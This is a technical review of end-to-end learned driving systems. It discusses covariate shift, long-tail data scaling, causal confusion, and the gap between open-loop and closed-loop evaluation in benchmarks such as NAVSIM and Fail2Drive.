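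Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a way to avoid impossible positions. They add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording. The machine physically follows each disturbance, and the recording shows how the expert corrects it. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, under assumptions that include an expert who can recover from disturbances. Unlike DAgger, the method does not require repeatedly returning to the expert for advice. In tests on simulated walking robots, it did about as well as more elaborate methods or better. On a public road, it would make a driver's car swerve slightly at random, so it is easier to use in a simulator or on a test track.

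Zhang and colleagues also show that if a system is stable by itself, a network controlling it can avoid exponential error growth by choosing several actions at once and completing them before choosing again, a practice called action chunking. Disturbances then die away during each sequence instead of immediately affecting the network's next decision. A car comes closer to meeting the stability condition when the network outputs a path and a separate controller keeps the car on it. However, action chunking slows the car's reactions. Eight actions at ten a second take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 12 metres without responding to anything new.

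DAgger-style expert corrections address the errors a network actually makes, but they are hard to collect. Yadav and colleagues note that manual labelling limits how far the method can scale. An unfinished network has to drive, and a human has to judge the right steering for the situations it gets into. Supervised cars on the road supply similar corrections whenever a driver intervenes. These are less complete than DAgger's because they start only when the driver takes over and are missing for every error the driver overlooks or tolerates.

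More recent methods train the network on its own errors in simulation, using the original recording of a human driver as the correction. Yadav and colleagues trained a network that predicts six seconds of a car's path. The simulator carries out the first part of the prediction, which leaves the car slightly off the human's path, and the network predicts again from there. Training compares each new prediction with the path the human took, so the network learns to return to that path.

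Their results with ordinary training show covariate shift clearly. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the network's off-road rate was 1.0% when it followed a whole six-second prediction and 5.7% when it made a new one every half second. Each new plan started from a position that earlier errors had displaced, which outweighed the expected benefit of planning more often. Training the network on its own simulated driving cut the off-road rate at half-second intervals by 67% and collisions by 22%. On two other sets of recordings, collisions fell by 35% and 17%. The two kinds of training performed about equally well when the network followed a single six-second prediction.

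Training normally lets a late error change all the earlier predictions that led to it. Yadav and colleagues found that this made the network depend on the planning interval used in training, and collisions rose at other intervals. They suspect that the network learned to steer into positions from which the next stretch was easy to predict. When they blocked the connection between successive plans, the network had to learn to recover from whatever position it was in, and the benefit carried over better to shorter intervals.

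This approach needs no new human labels, but it needs extra computation. The surrounding traffic is replayed from recordings, so it doesn't react to the trained car. Yadav and colleagues tried letting a network control the other cars too, but the network largely reproduced the recordings. The human's original path may also stop being the right target. If a drifting car reaches a gap two seconds late, rejoining that path could mean driving into a vehicle that has since filled the gap. Six seconds is also too short to show errors that build up over minutes.

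Reinforcement learning doesn't require a recorded path for the car to return to, so the network can also practise recoveries that no human demonstrated. Yadav and colleagues describe such methods as difficult to tune, and recoveries learned in the simulator still have to work on the road.

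## Rare situations and the returns to more driving data

A network that can recover from its own errors still has to learn what to do in situations that seldom appear in recordings of human driving. Few drivers will meet a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light, but a large fleet will regularly meet situations like these. How much this long tail of rare situations matters depends on how steeply their frequency falls from the most common to the rarest.

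One simple model of how often unusual situations occur is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the *r*-th most common situation is proportional to *r*^(−β). If unusual situations make up 10% of all driving and β is 2, those after the hundredth account for about 0.06% of driving. If β is 1.25, they account for 2.7%, although none exceeds 0.007% by itself. In that case, engineers who dealt with the first hundred one by one would still have more than a quarter of unusual driving left to address.

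*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an essay by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) for Mobileye, argues that learning a situation ten times rarer can take a hundred times as many recordings. If a network needed to see each situation a fixed number of times, it would take only ten times as many.

### How common examples drown out rare ones

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument concerns stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, which shifts the weights slightly after each example to reduce the error on it. They imagine that 90% of the examples are of one common type that has two equally good answers. A driver behind a slow van, for example, might reasonably overtake or stay behind it, but a recording shows only one of these. The other 10% are rare situations, each with a single right answer.

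A rare situation that makes up a share *p* of the examples appears about *pT* times in *T* training steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weights the same way, so the total push, or signal, is proportional to *pT*.

The common examples also push the weights. Even if the network correctly gives overtaking and waiting a 50% chance each, every recording shows one of them and pulls the network towards it. These pulls cancel out on average, but their running total wanders, as the score does in a long series of coin tosses, and its typical size after *T* steps is proportional to √*T*. If the input has *d* dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of each pull lies in the direction that matters for the rare situation. The noise is then about √(*T*/*d*), which gives

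signal / noise ≈ *pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

The network can learn the situation reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which happens when

*T* ≈ 1 / (*dp*²)

When *d* is 10,000, a one-in-a-million situation takes 100 million steps to learn and appears 100 times in those steps. A one-in-ten-million situation takes 10 billion steps and appears 1,000 times. The network needs more examples of the rarer situation because more noise builds up between them.

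The same reasoning extends to the whole tail. Let ε be the share of driving taken up by situations the network has not yet learned. If it has learned the first *r* on the list, ε is roughly proportional to *r*^(1−β), and the next situation has a frequency proportional to *r*^(−β), or ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that frequency in place of *p* gives

*T* ∝ 1 / (*d* ε^(2β/(β−1)))

For β = 2 the exponent of ε is 4, so halving the unlearned share takes 16 times as much training. For β = 1.25 the exponent is 10, and halving the share takes 1,024 times as much. The exponent grows without limit as β approaches 1.

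### Which parts of the argument hold up

Half of each exponent comes from the tail alone. If a network needed only a fixed number of sightings, *T* would be proportional to 1/*p* and the exponents would be 2 and 5, so halving the unlearned share would still take 4 or 32 times as much data. Progress in the tail is therefore likely to be slow with or without the noise. How slow depends heavily on β, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no measured value of β for driving.

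The noise is easier to avoid. It arises because common situations have several right answers and each recording shows only one. Developers can remove some of the ambiguity by giving the network the route, so that it doesn't have to infer whether the driver meant to turn. They could also train it on several acceptable paths at once, so that these examples would not change a network that already balanced the paths correctly.

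The noise also seems to fade as training succeeds. In the ideal network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, separate neurons handle the rare situations and output zero for the common one. With the type of neuron they use, an example doesn't change a neuron's incoming weights if the neuron outputs zero for it. Common examples can therefore disturb these neurons only until the network reaches this arrangement, so the 1/*p*² rule is better read as an estimate than as a proven minimum.

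Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go too far in calling the limits "information-theoretic". Each rare situation in their construction has one fixed answer, so a program that stored every example would know the answer after seeing the situation once. The limits come instead from the training method. Their derivation doesn't cover the modified methods that developers often use, such as AdamW, which rescales the adjustment to each weight according to the size of its recent adjustments. They conjecture, without proof, that deep networks would do even worse than their simple one.

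The construction also allows the right answers in different rare situations to be chosen at random, so learning one doesn't help with the next. This makes the problem harder than real driving, where a network that has learned to brake for a mattress has probably learned something about fallen branches.

Selecting data would change the calculation most. Suppose developers search their recordings and make the one-in-a-million situation ten times as common in the training set. The number of training steps falls a hundredfold, from 100 million to 1 million, and those steps need only ten examples of the situation. The developers would still have to record about 10 million situations to find ten natural examples, so the amount of recording falls only tenfold. They also have to recognise the situation in their recordings, and they can't raise the share of every situation at once.

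Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells an alternative to pure end-to-end systems, and the essay ends by directing readers to a Mobileye product as a way around the problem. However, the essay concludes only that collecting more data without further thought has diminishing returns, and that end-to-end learning may still work. That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact exponents.

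### A mistaken comparison with language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their theory with the "Chinchilla law" for large language models. In their account, error falls as *T*^(−α) with α below 0.1, so a hundredfold reduction would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The Chinchilla study itself, published by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, has a different formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

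Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and β is an exponent unrelated to the Zipf exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28. With that exponent, reducing the last term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data, a tiny fraction of 10²⁰. However, the formula also implies that the loss can never fall below *E*, the part that remains with unlimited data and an unlimited network.

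Measurements on driving networks show why this floor matters and how it can make an exponent look very small.

### Path error and hours of driving

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple network on 16 hours of NVIDIA's recordings, then on 32, and so on up to 8,192. The recordings came from more than ten countries. The network planned the next three seconds of driving from one front-camera image, the car's current motion and a command such as "turn". The researchers tested it open-loop in places absent from the training data, measuring how far the end of the planned path was from where the human driver had gone.

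Doubling the training data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error by 2.6%, from 93.6 cm to 91.2 cm. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data. A 3% reduction would take about 29,000 more hours, and a 5% reduction about 273,000, which is 33 times the original dataset.

These estimates come from a curve that they fitted to all ten dataset sizes. If the network trained on 16 hours has an error of about 1, the error after *h* hours is

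error ≈ 0.543 + 1.358 × *h*^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours, the total is 0.581. Unlimited data could remove only the second term, which is 0.038, or 6.6% of the total. The exponent is fairly large at 0.396, but a curve fitted without a floor to the last two measurements would have an exponent of about 0.04. A very small exponent can therefore be a sign that performance is close to a floor, in which case even 10²⁰ times as much data would not improve it a hundredfold.

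The floor depends partly on the network. A larger network, with 31.5 million weights instead of 18.4 million, needed only about 3,000 hours of data to reach the error that the smaller one reached with 8,192. For lane changes it needed 1,815 hours, 78% fewer. The estimates for the smaller network may also be too optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted a curve to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach that error, when it actually took 8,192.

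This average is a poor measure of performance in rare situations. Nearly 92% of the selected data was lane keeping, 5% was turns and 3% was lane changes. After 8,192 hours the error was 0.88 metres in lane keeping but 1.73 metres in turns. Truly rare events hardly affect the average, because a 10-metre mistake in one of every 100,000 test cases would add only a tenth of a millimetre. The network could have been improving or failing in such cases while the curve flattened.

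Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a steadier improvement. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they collected the ONE-Drive dataset of about 4 million short demonstrations, or 30,000 hours. Their network used seven cameras and lidar, and also learned to map the road and predict the movements of other vehicles. Its open-loop error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, and the fitted formula sets no lower limit on the error. By this formula, doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes roughly 40 times as much data.

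### Whether the cars also drove better

Naumann and colleagues then let their networks drive in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car went before leaving the drivable area. That distance rose as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 km, although the path error kept falling. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. The researchers attributed the plateau partly to covariate shift.

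Zheng and colleagues reconstructed 100 real scenes in a simulator and scored the driving on five measures. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion and the lack of an explicit penalty for breaking rules.

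Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that closed-loop driving kept improving with scale. They used 447,000 hours of recordings, covering 5.6 million miles, of safety drivers controlling Waymo's cars by hand. They trained 84 networks with between 0.9 million and 118 million weights, and varied the amount of computation by a factor of more than 100. The networks received the positions, speeds and sizes of nearby road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights, rather than camera images. From these they predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

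Baniodeh and colleagues tested driving by briefly retraining these networks to follow a route and running each one through 30-second simulated scenarios. The car failed a scenario if it caused a collision or covered significantly more or less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell toward a constant as training used more computation. The researchers had picked the scenarios for interest and variety, so the results can't be converted into failures per mile of ordinary driving. They also caution that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a law relating computation to closed-loop results.

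In this study, more computation meant a larger network as well as more data. For every tenfold increase in computation, the best combination was a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many training examples. We therefore can't tell from the improvement what another 100,000 hours of driving would do for a network of fixed size.

| | Naumann and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Baniodeh and colleagues |
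|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One camera image | Seven cameras and lidar | Positions of road users, road layout and traffic lights |
| Largest dataset | 8,192 hours | About 30,000 hours | 447,000 hours |
| What grew | Data, with a few larger networks tried | Data | Data and network together |
| Driving test | Two quiet motorway scenarios | 100 reconstructed scenes | Selected 30-second scenarios |
| Result | No improvement after 256 hours | Safety gains slowed | Failures kept falling towards a constant |

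The difference in input may explain much of the disagreement. NVIDIA's networks learned from real images and then had to drive using artificial ones, which could have limited their performance however much they had learned. Waymo's networks received lists of positions, which have much the same form in a simulator as in a recording. But this also meant that perception had already been done for them. If a car's perception system fails to detect a mattress, a planner that receives only processed scenes can't learn to avoid it. The Waymo curve therefore leaves out the data needed to learn to recognise rare objects, which may account for a large part of the rare situations a car must handle.

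Waymo's networks were also better protected against small errors. They received five seconds of history, whereas NVIDIA's worked from a single moment. They chose each movement from a fixed set instead of calculating exact coordinates, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect helps stop small errors from building up. At every step, the software generated 128 possible paths and favoured one that was close to the rest, with an adjustment for progress along the route.

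The NVIDIA test was very narrow. At 100 km/h, a kilometre takes 36 seconds, and no carmaker could sell an assistant that left the road that often. So the plateau is not a realistic estimate of what a commercial developer gains from thousands of hours of data. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared networks that differed in many ways at once.

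A newer experiment suggests that processed input is not enough to prevent an early plateau. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on processed nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Their imitation-trained network's driving levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. None of these studies changed the input, network and test one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

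### Choosing which data to add

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a small amount of targeted data would improve their network. They chose two types of scenario in which it did badly and added examples of each, while keeping the training set at 2 million demonstrations. For the rarer type, which involved joining a main road, they raised the number of examples from 643 to 2,569, and the path error in those scenarios fell by roughly a quarter. For the other type, they raised it from 4,972 to 21,836, and the error fell by 33%.

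The general trend in Zheng and colleagues' data suggests that cutting the average error by a quarter would take more than four times as much data of every kind, or at least 6 million extra demonstrations. Fewer than 2,000 well-chosen demonstrations had a similar effect on the error in a single scenario. They conclude that collecting targeted data is more efficient than collecting data indiscriminately. This is plausible, but their experiment had no comparison group given random data, and they measured only open-loop error.

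Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, did include such a comparison. They started with a network trained on 1,000 clips of ten seconds each and had about 31,500 more to choose from, recorded in four cities. For each city, they ran small trials and fitted the curve

gain from *n* clips ≈ *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/τ))

where *a* is the most that the city's clips could contribute and τ sets how quickly their value runs out. The selection program then added clips one at a time from whichever city promised the largest further gain. Boston and Singapore were the most useful at first. Pittsburgh's clips improved the network more slowly but for longer, and those from Las Vegas added little.

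The network initially scored 72.0 on a benchmark that combines nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Adding 4,000 random clips raised the score to 80.4, while adding 4,000 selected clips raised it to 84.3. About 720 selected clips were enough to match the 4,000 random ones, a reduction of about 82%. The reduction was smaller, at 60 to 70%, when all the available clips came from a collection that people had already filtered for difficult driving. These datasets are small by industry standards, and a benchmark score can't show how a car would do in the rarest situations.

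Another selection method picked the clips on which the network was least certain what to do. It did worse than random choice, with 4,000 clips raising the score only to 73.5. Uncertainty may therefore be a poor guide to valuable data. A network should be uncertain when several actions are equally good, so the method may have collected ambiguous situations instead of instructive ones. In the Mobileye derivation, ambiguous situations are the examples that add noise.

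Selection can only find situations that someone, or some program, already knows how to look for. For the rest, a network has to apply what it learned elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing two types of scenario from the training data. One was steering around an obstacle at motorway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network's error there was larger than in similar scenarios it had trained on, but with 2 million the gap had closed. The researchers believe the network combined high-speed driving with what it had learned about steering around obstacles at low speed. This is evidence against treating every rare situation as a separate problem. However, both parts of this one were common in the training data, which may not be true of a truly strange event.

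### What a large fleet can add

Nebot and Berrio Perez are much more optimistic, writing that early experience with deployed systems suggests end-to-end learning can handle rare situations. In their account, networks trained on millions of hours of driving from large fleets respond properly to roadworks, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians without being programmed to. They rely on the reinforcement-learning stage for the rare cases that imitation handles badly.

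The scaling studies support parts of this view. Tesla's version 14 software is about 30 times as large as version 12, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, and both the NVIDIA and Waymo studies found that larger networks make better use of data. The fitted curve for NVIDIA's smaller network implies that a million hours of driving data would reduce its error by less than 6%, so collecting more data from a fleet is of little use if the network is too small to learn from it.

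Baniodeh and colleagues also found that networks can learn from the vehicles around a car as well as from its own driver. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of human driving in the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so observed miles may be less useful for cars with simpler equipment.

A fleet's greatest advantage is probably that it can find rare events. If a situation arises once in 10 million kilometres, a million cars that each drive 30 km a day will meet it about three times a day, while a thousand cars would meet it about once every 11 months. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Rivian, an American carmaker, plans to collect such events with a recorder that uploads only "important, interesting events". The experiments on data selection suggest that this is sensible, provided that the recorder uses a better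 criterion for "interesting" than uncertainty alone.

Some evidence also supports the second training stage. Jeon and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes, and it collided and left the road far less often than the imitation-trained network. Repeated practice probably let it learn more from each recording. However, the test was easier than city driving because the researchers had to leave out every scene with traffic lights.

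Jeon and colleagues then examined what the networks had learned about other vehicles by training a simple classifier to predict a nearby vehicle's future position from a network's internal values. With more training data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles that didn't matter. But in near-collisions, accurate information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared in the networks' internal values too late. Correcting a mistaken prediction inside a network usually made its plan safer, which suggests that the weakness was in anticipating the other vehicle rather than choosing a response.

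Nebot and Berrio Perez have no direct measurement of how the software performs in rare situations. They cite Tesla's own collision figures, which they call indicative and not definitive. Those figures come from supervised cars, so they leave out any rare situation in which the software failed but the driver braked in time to avoid a collision.

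## Controlled tests in unfamiliar situations and places

In a controlled test, researchers can remove the supervising driver's influence by letting the software drive alone. They change one thing about the situation and check whether the software still drives correctly. Many learned driving systems fail such tests because of causal confusion, which means they rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right action in training.

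### Brake lights and red lights

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imaginary cars that learn by copying a human driver. The first car's camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, that light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second car drives better, despite having less information, because its camera doesn't show the dashboard and its network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

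To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained networks with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's moves almost perfectly on held-out recordings. In Pong, the network given the number predicted moves even better than the one without it, but played worse. Depending on the task, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

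In an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a network that received the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that didn't. When the two networks drove, the one with past positions covered 46% less distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Past positions reveal what the driver was already doing, and drivers usually continue doing it, so a network can achieve a low error by copying past behaviour. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem". History isn't always harmful, since the networks in Waymo's scaling study received five seconds of it and still drove better as they grew.

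De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that could work with any of its inputs switched off. If *X* is the list of inputs and *G* is a list of ones and zeros of the same length, the network computes *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*), where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The researchers then searched for the best *G* by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking an expert about situations in which different choices of *G* led to different actions. Their method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. But *n* inputs allow 2ⁿ choices of *G*, and a camera image doesn't come divided into separate causes. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked to guide the network's training.

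Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar shortcut in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their cars often failed to start again after stopping, which they call the "inertia problem". Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while its camera takes ten pictures a second. The human driver stays put in all but the last of these 300 or so pictures, so a network that learns "if the speed is zero, stay" is right for more than 99% of them. When the network later drives and stops at a red light, the speed is again zero, so the car may stay where it is after the light turns green.

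As the training data increased from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still. In most conditions, the network trained on 10 hours drove best. All the recordings came from one small town, so extra hours mainly added examples of the same few situations. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the picture made it rely less on the measured speed. In a new town without traffic, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

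### Planning a path without looking at the road

An open-loop test can miss such shortcuts because the human in the recording does the braking and pulling away. The clearest demonstration used nuScenes, the recordings on which most researchers then compared end-to-end planners. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) described a small network that received only the car's own recent motion, with no camera or lidar data. Its average path error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used these sensors.

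In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a network that received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command such as "turn left". They withheld the car's past path because a human had driven it, which might have given the network an unfair advantage. They compared the network with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, and with a rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed.

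| Planner | Average path error | Plans that hit an obstacle | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| The car's own motion and a command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Replacing the camera images with blank ones increased VAD's error by only 9 cm. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 metres. This is because the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, where its current motion predicts the next three seconds very well. Li and colleagues introduced the measure in the kerb column, which shows what the usual scores left out.

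These results greatly reduced confidence in path error as a measure of driving, but researchers still disagree about how much of open-loop testing to give up. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the test data and the measures are at fault. *DriveE2E* (2025) partly supports this. On more varied traffic, the camera-free network had the largest path error and also drove worst in closed loop, but VAD had the smallest path error while UniAD completed the most trips. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as supporting evidence.

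NAVSIM is a later benchmark that tries to keep the convenience of recordings while measuring something closer to safety. It takes a four-second plan, simulates the car following it among the recorded traffic and calculates

score = *N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*P*) / 12

*N* is zero if the car causes a serious collision, and *D* is zero if it leaves the road. If either is zero, so is the whole score. *T* rewards keeping clear of imminent collisions, *C* rewards comfort, and *P* rewards progress along the route.

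Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results to see whether NAVSIM's score predicts closed-loop driving better than path error does. Among seven systems, path error was almost useless as a predictor. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst closed-loop driving score. NAVSIM's score put eight systems in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order), though eight systems is a small sample. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving, which may be why NAVSIM's progress score (*P*) predicted the result better than its collision score (*N*) did. The system with the best collision score came only fifth in closed loop.

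A high place in a ranking also doesn't show that a system can drive. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published systems, including UniAD, on 269 ordinary turns in three simulators built from recordings of real streets. Four of them have comparable results on NAVSIM, where they planned 86 to 95% of turns correctly. When they had to drive the turns, they passed between 9 and 68%, depending on the system and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. Replays of the human drivers passed 88 to 100%. About nine in ten failures involved no other vehicle. Most often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

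Gao and colleagues then looked for the cause by altering single turns. Rotating a car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it had otherwise passed, while moving it 5 cm sideways made almost no difference. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan slightly to cancel the car's heading error. The car then passed 36 of them, compared with only 3 when the same rotation was applied in a random direction. So small heading errors, which can't build up in an open-loop test, account for about half of the failures they examined. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a different weakness, which is that a plan may score well even though the car's controller can't follow it. Smoothing the plans was enough to win a closed-loop driving competition.

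### Fail2Drive: the same road with one thing changed

Closed-loop tests can overstate how well a driving system generalises if it has already practised the test situations. The standard CARLA benchmarks reuse the same obstacles and events in training and testing, so a high score may reflect memory. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to distinguish memory from generalisation.

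The test consists of 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and surrounding traffic. The first is a standard CARLA situation, or sometimes an ordinary drive with nothing in the way, and the second contains a new element. For example, a deer may cross the road where a pedestrian did, or roadworks may lack their warning sign. A system that can't handle the bend or the traffic should fail on both routes, so that weakness doesn't affect the comparison. If a system passes the first route and consistently fails the second, the change caused the failure.

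Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned systems three times each. The figures below are success rates.

| System | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras; includes a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
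| SimLingo | One camera; includes a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact positions of objects | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned systems fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. PlanT 2.0 fell furthest, although the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so perception errors can't explain its fall.

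For the four strongest systems (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), the drop in performance depended on the kind of change. Performance was measured by a combined score, 2*DS*/(*D* + *S*), where *S* is the success rate and *D* is a driving score with points deducted for each infraction. The combined score fell by about 4% when the new element was irrelevant, such as roadworks beside the road, and by 7% when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. These results are encouraging because they show that braking for a pedestrian carried over to some animals. But the score fell by 34% when the car had to steer around something new.

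The shortcuts were clearest when the researchers changed the roadworks. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the familiar version and 0 when they removed the traffic cones, even though the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. Neither model had learned the general rule of going around whatever blocks its lane.

The largest fall, 53.6%, came in situations that required behaviour absent from the car's training. SimLingo was supposed to stay behind a group of pedestrians walking along its lane, but it hit them in 87% of runs. The text it produced often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. In another test, a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a picture on it of the road continuing ahead. The car had to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removed the wall. All four systems fell from about 100 to 0, including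 TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance and should detect the wall despite the picture.

The paired design is weaker for these tests than for the roadworks. The wall route is paired with a familiar open road, so the comparison shows that the wall caused the crash but not that its strangeness did. CARLA's training situations contain only obstacles that a car can get past, and a system that has never learned to wait at a blocked road might also hit a row of ordinary parked lorries. Performance also fell sharply in a separate test with roads blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales. The 53.6% therefore includes the effect of a harder task as well as the effect of unfamiliarity. A human supervisor would probably see a row of lorries in time to brake, so this weakness could remain almost harmless until the car drives without a supervisor.

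Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rule-based expert in the last row of the table specifically to handle their new situations, so that they could check that every route was solvable. Its score therefore shows how well rules can perform when their developers know the situations in advance, not that hand-written rules generalise better than learning. Gao and colleagues cite another test, of 28 kinds of event, in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned systems in 62%. That is better evidence for rules, but its strength depends on whether the planner's developers had those events in mind.

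### New towns, other simulators and other cars

Moving a system to a new place changes many things at once. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network in one CARLA town and tested it there and in a second town with different buildings and unfamiliar weather.

| Traffic | Success in the training town | Success in the new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
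| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The network drove well on the new streets when there were no other road users. Its performance dropped far more on the new streets when it had to respond to others. Part of the reason may be that it reacted best to the vehicle models and colours it had seen most often, which suggests it had learned to respond to particular cars more than to traffic in general.

Gao and colleagues collected turns that provide a harder test, because their simulators reconstruct real streets. Five of the systems, including one the researchers trained themselves, had a "home" simulator that their developers had used for training or reporting results. These systems passed 64% of turns at home and 36% elsewhere. WA-JEPA, for example, passed 68% in one simulator and 9% in another. The simulators differ in more than their streets, so these results don't measure geographical transfer alone.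 Still, a result from one simulator is a poor guide to performance in another, let alone in a new country.

A different type of car can cause similar trouble. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a paper on moving published driving networks into real vehicles, notes that improvements in score can reverse when the system that carries out the driving plans changes. Developers who want to sell one network to several carmakers therefore have to test it on each type of car, even if they all drive in the same city.

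In 2025, Waymo released a dataset of rare scenes on real roads. Xu and colleagues list it at 4,021 clips, all from the United States, and class it among the collections that favour valuable scenes over volume. Besides path error, it offers a score based on human ratings, so a system can get credit for a sensible plan that differs from the recorded driver's. This is fairer than scoring path error alone, but the test is still open-loop, so a good rating for the first few seconds of a plan can't show whether the car would have got through the scene.

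### Reinforcement learning and language models

Some developers hope that reasoning will help in situations missing from the driving recordings. Their networks include a language model trained on large amounts of text and images, from which it may have learned what a hay bale is even if no driving recording contains one. Some of these systems also describe the scene or reason in words before they choose a path.

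Fail2Drive provides little support for this hope so far. Orion had the smallest relative fall of the learned systems, but it failed almost half of the familiar routes, so it had fewer successes to lose. SimLingo was the best camera-only system on familiar routes, but its success rate fell by nearly a third on unfamiliar ones. SimLingo's invented cyclist also shows that training habits can shape a system's words as much as its steering.

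Gao and colleagues tested two newer systems that combine a language model with reinforcement learning. In Odyssey, the only simulator that no developer had used beforehand, AutoVLA passed 13% of turns and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 passed 28%. Two systems without that combination, garage and DrivoR, passed 41% and 38%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the systems differ in many other ways, but any benefit from reasoning was too small to make up for those differences on an ordinary turn.

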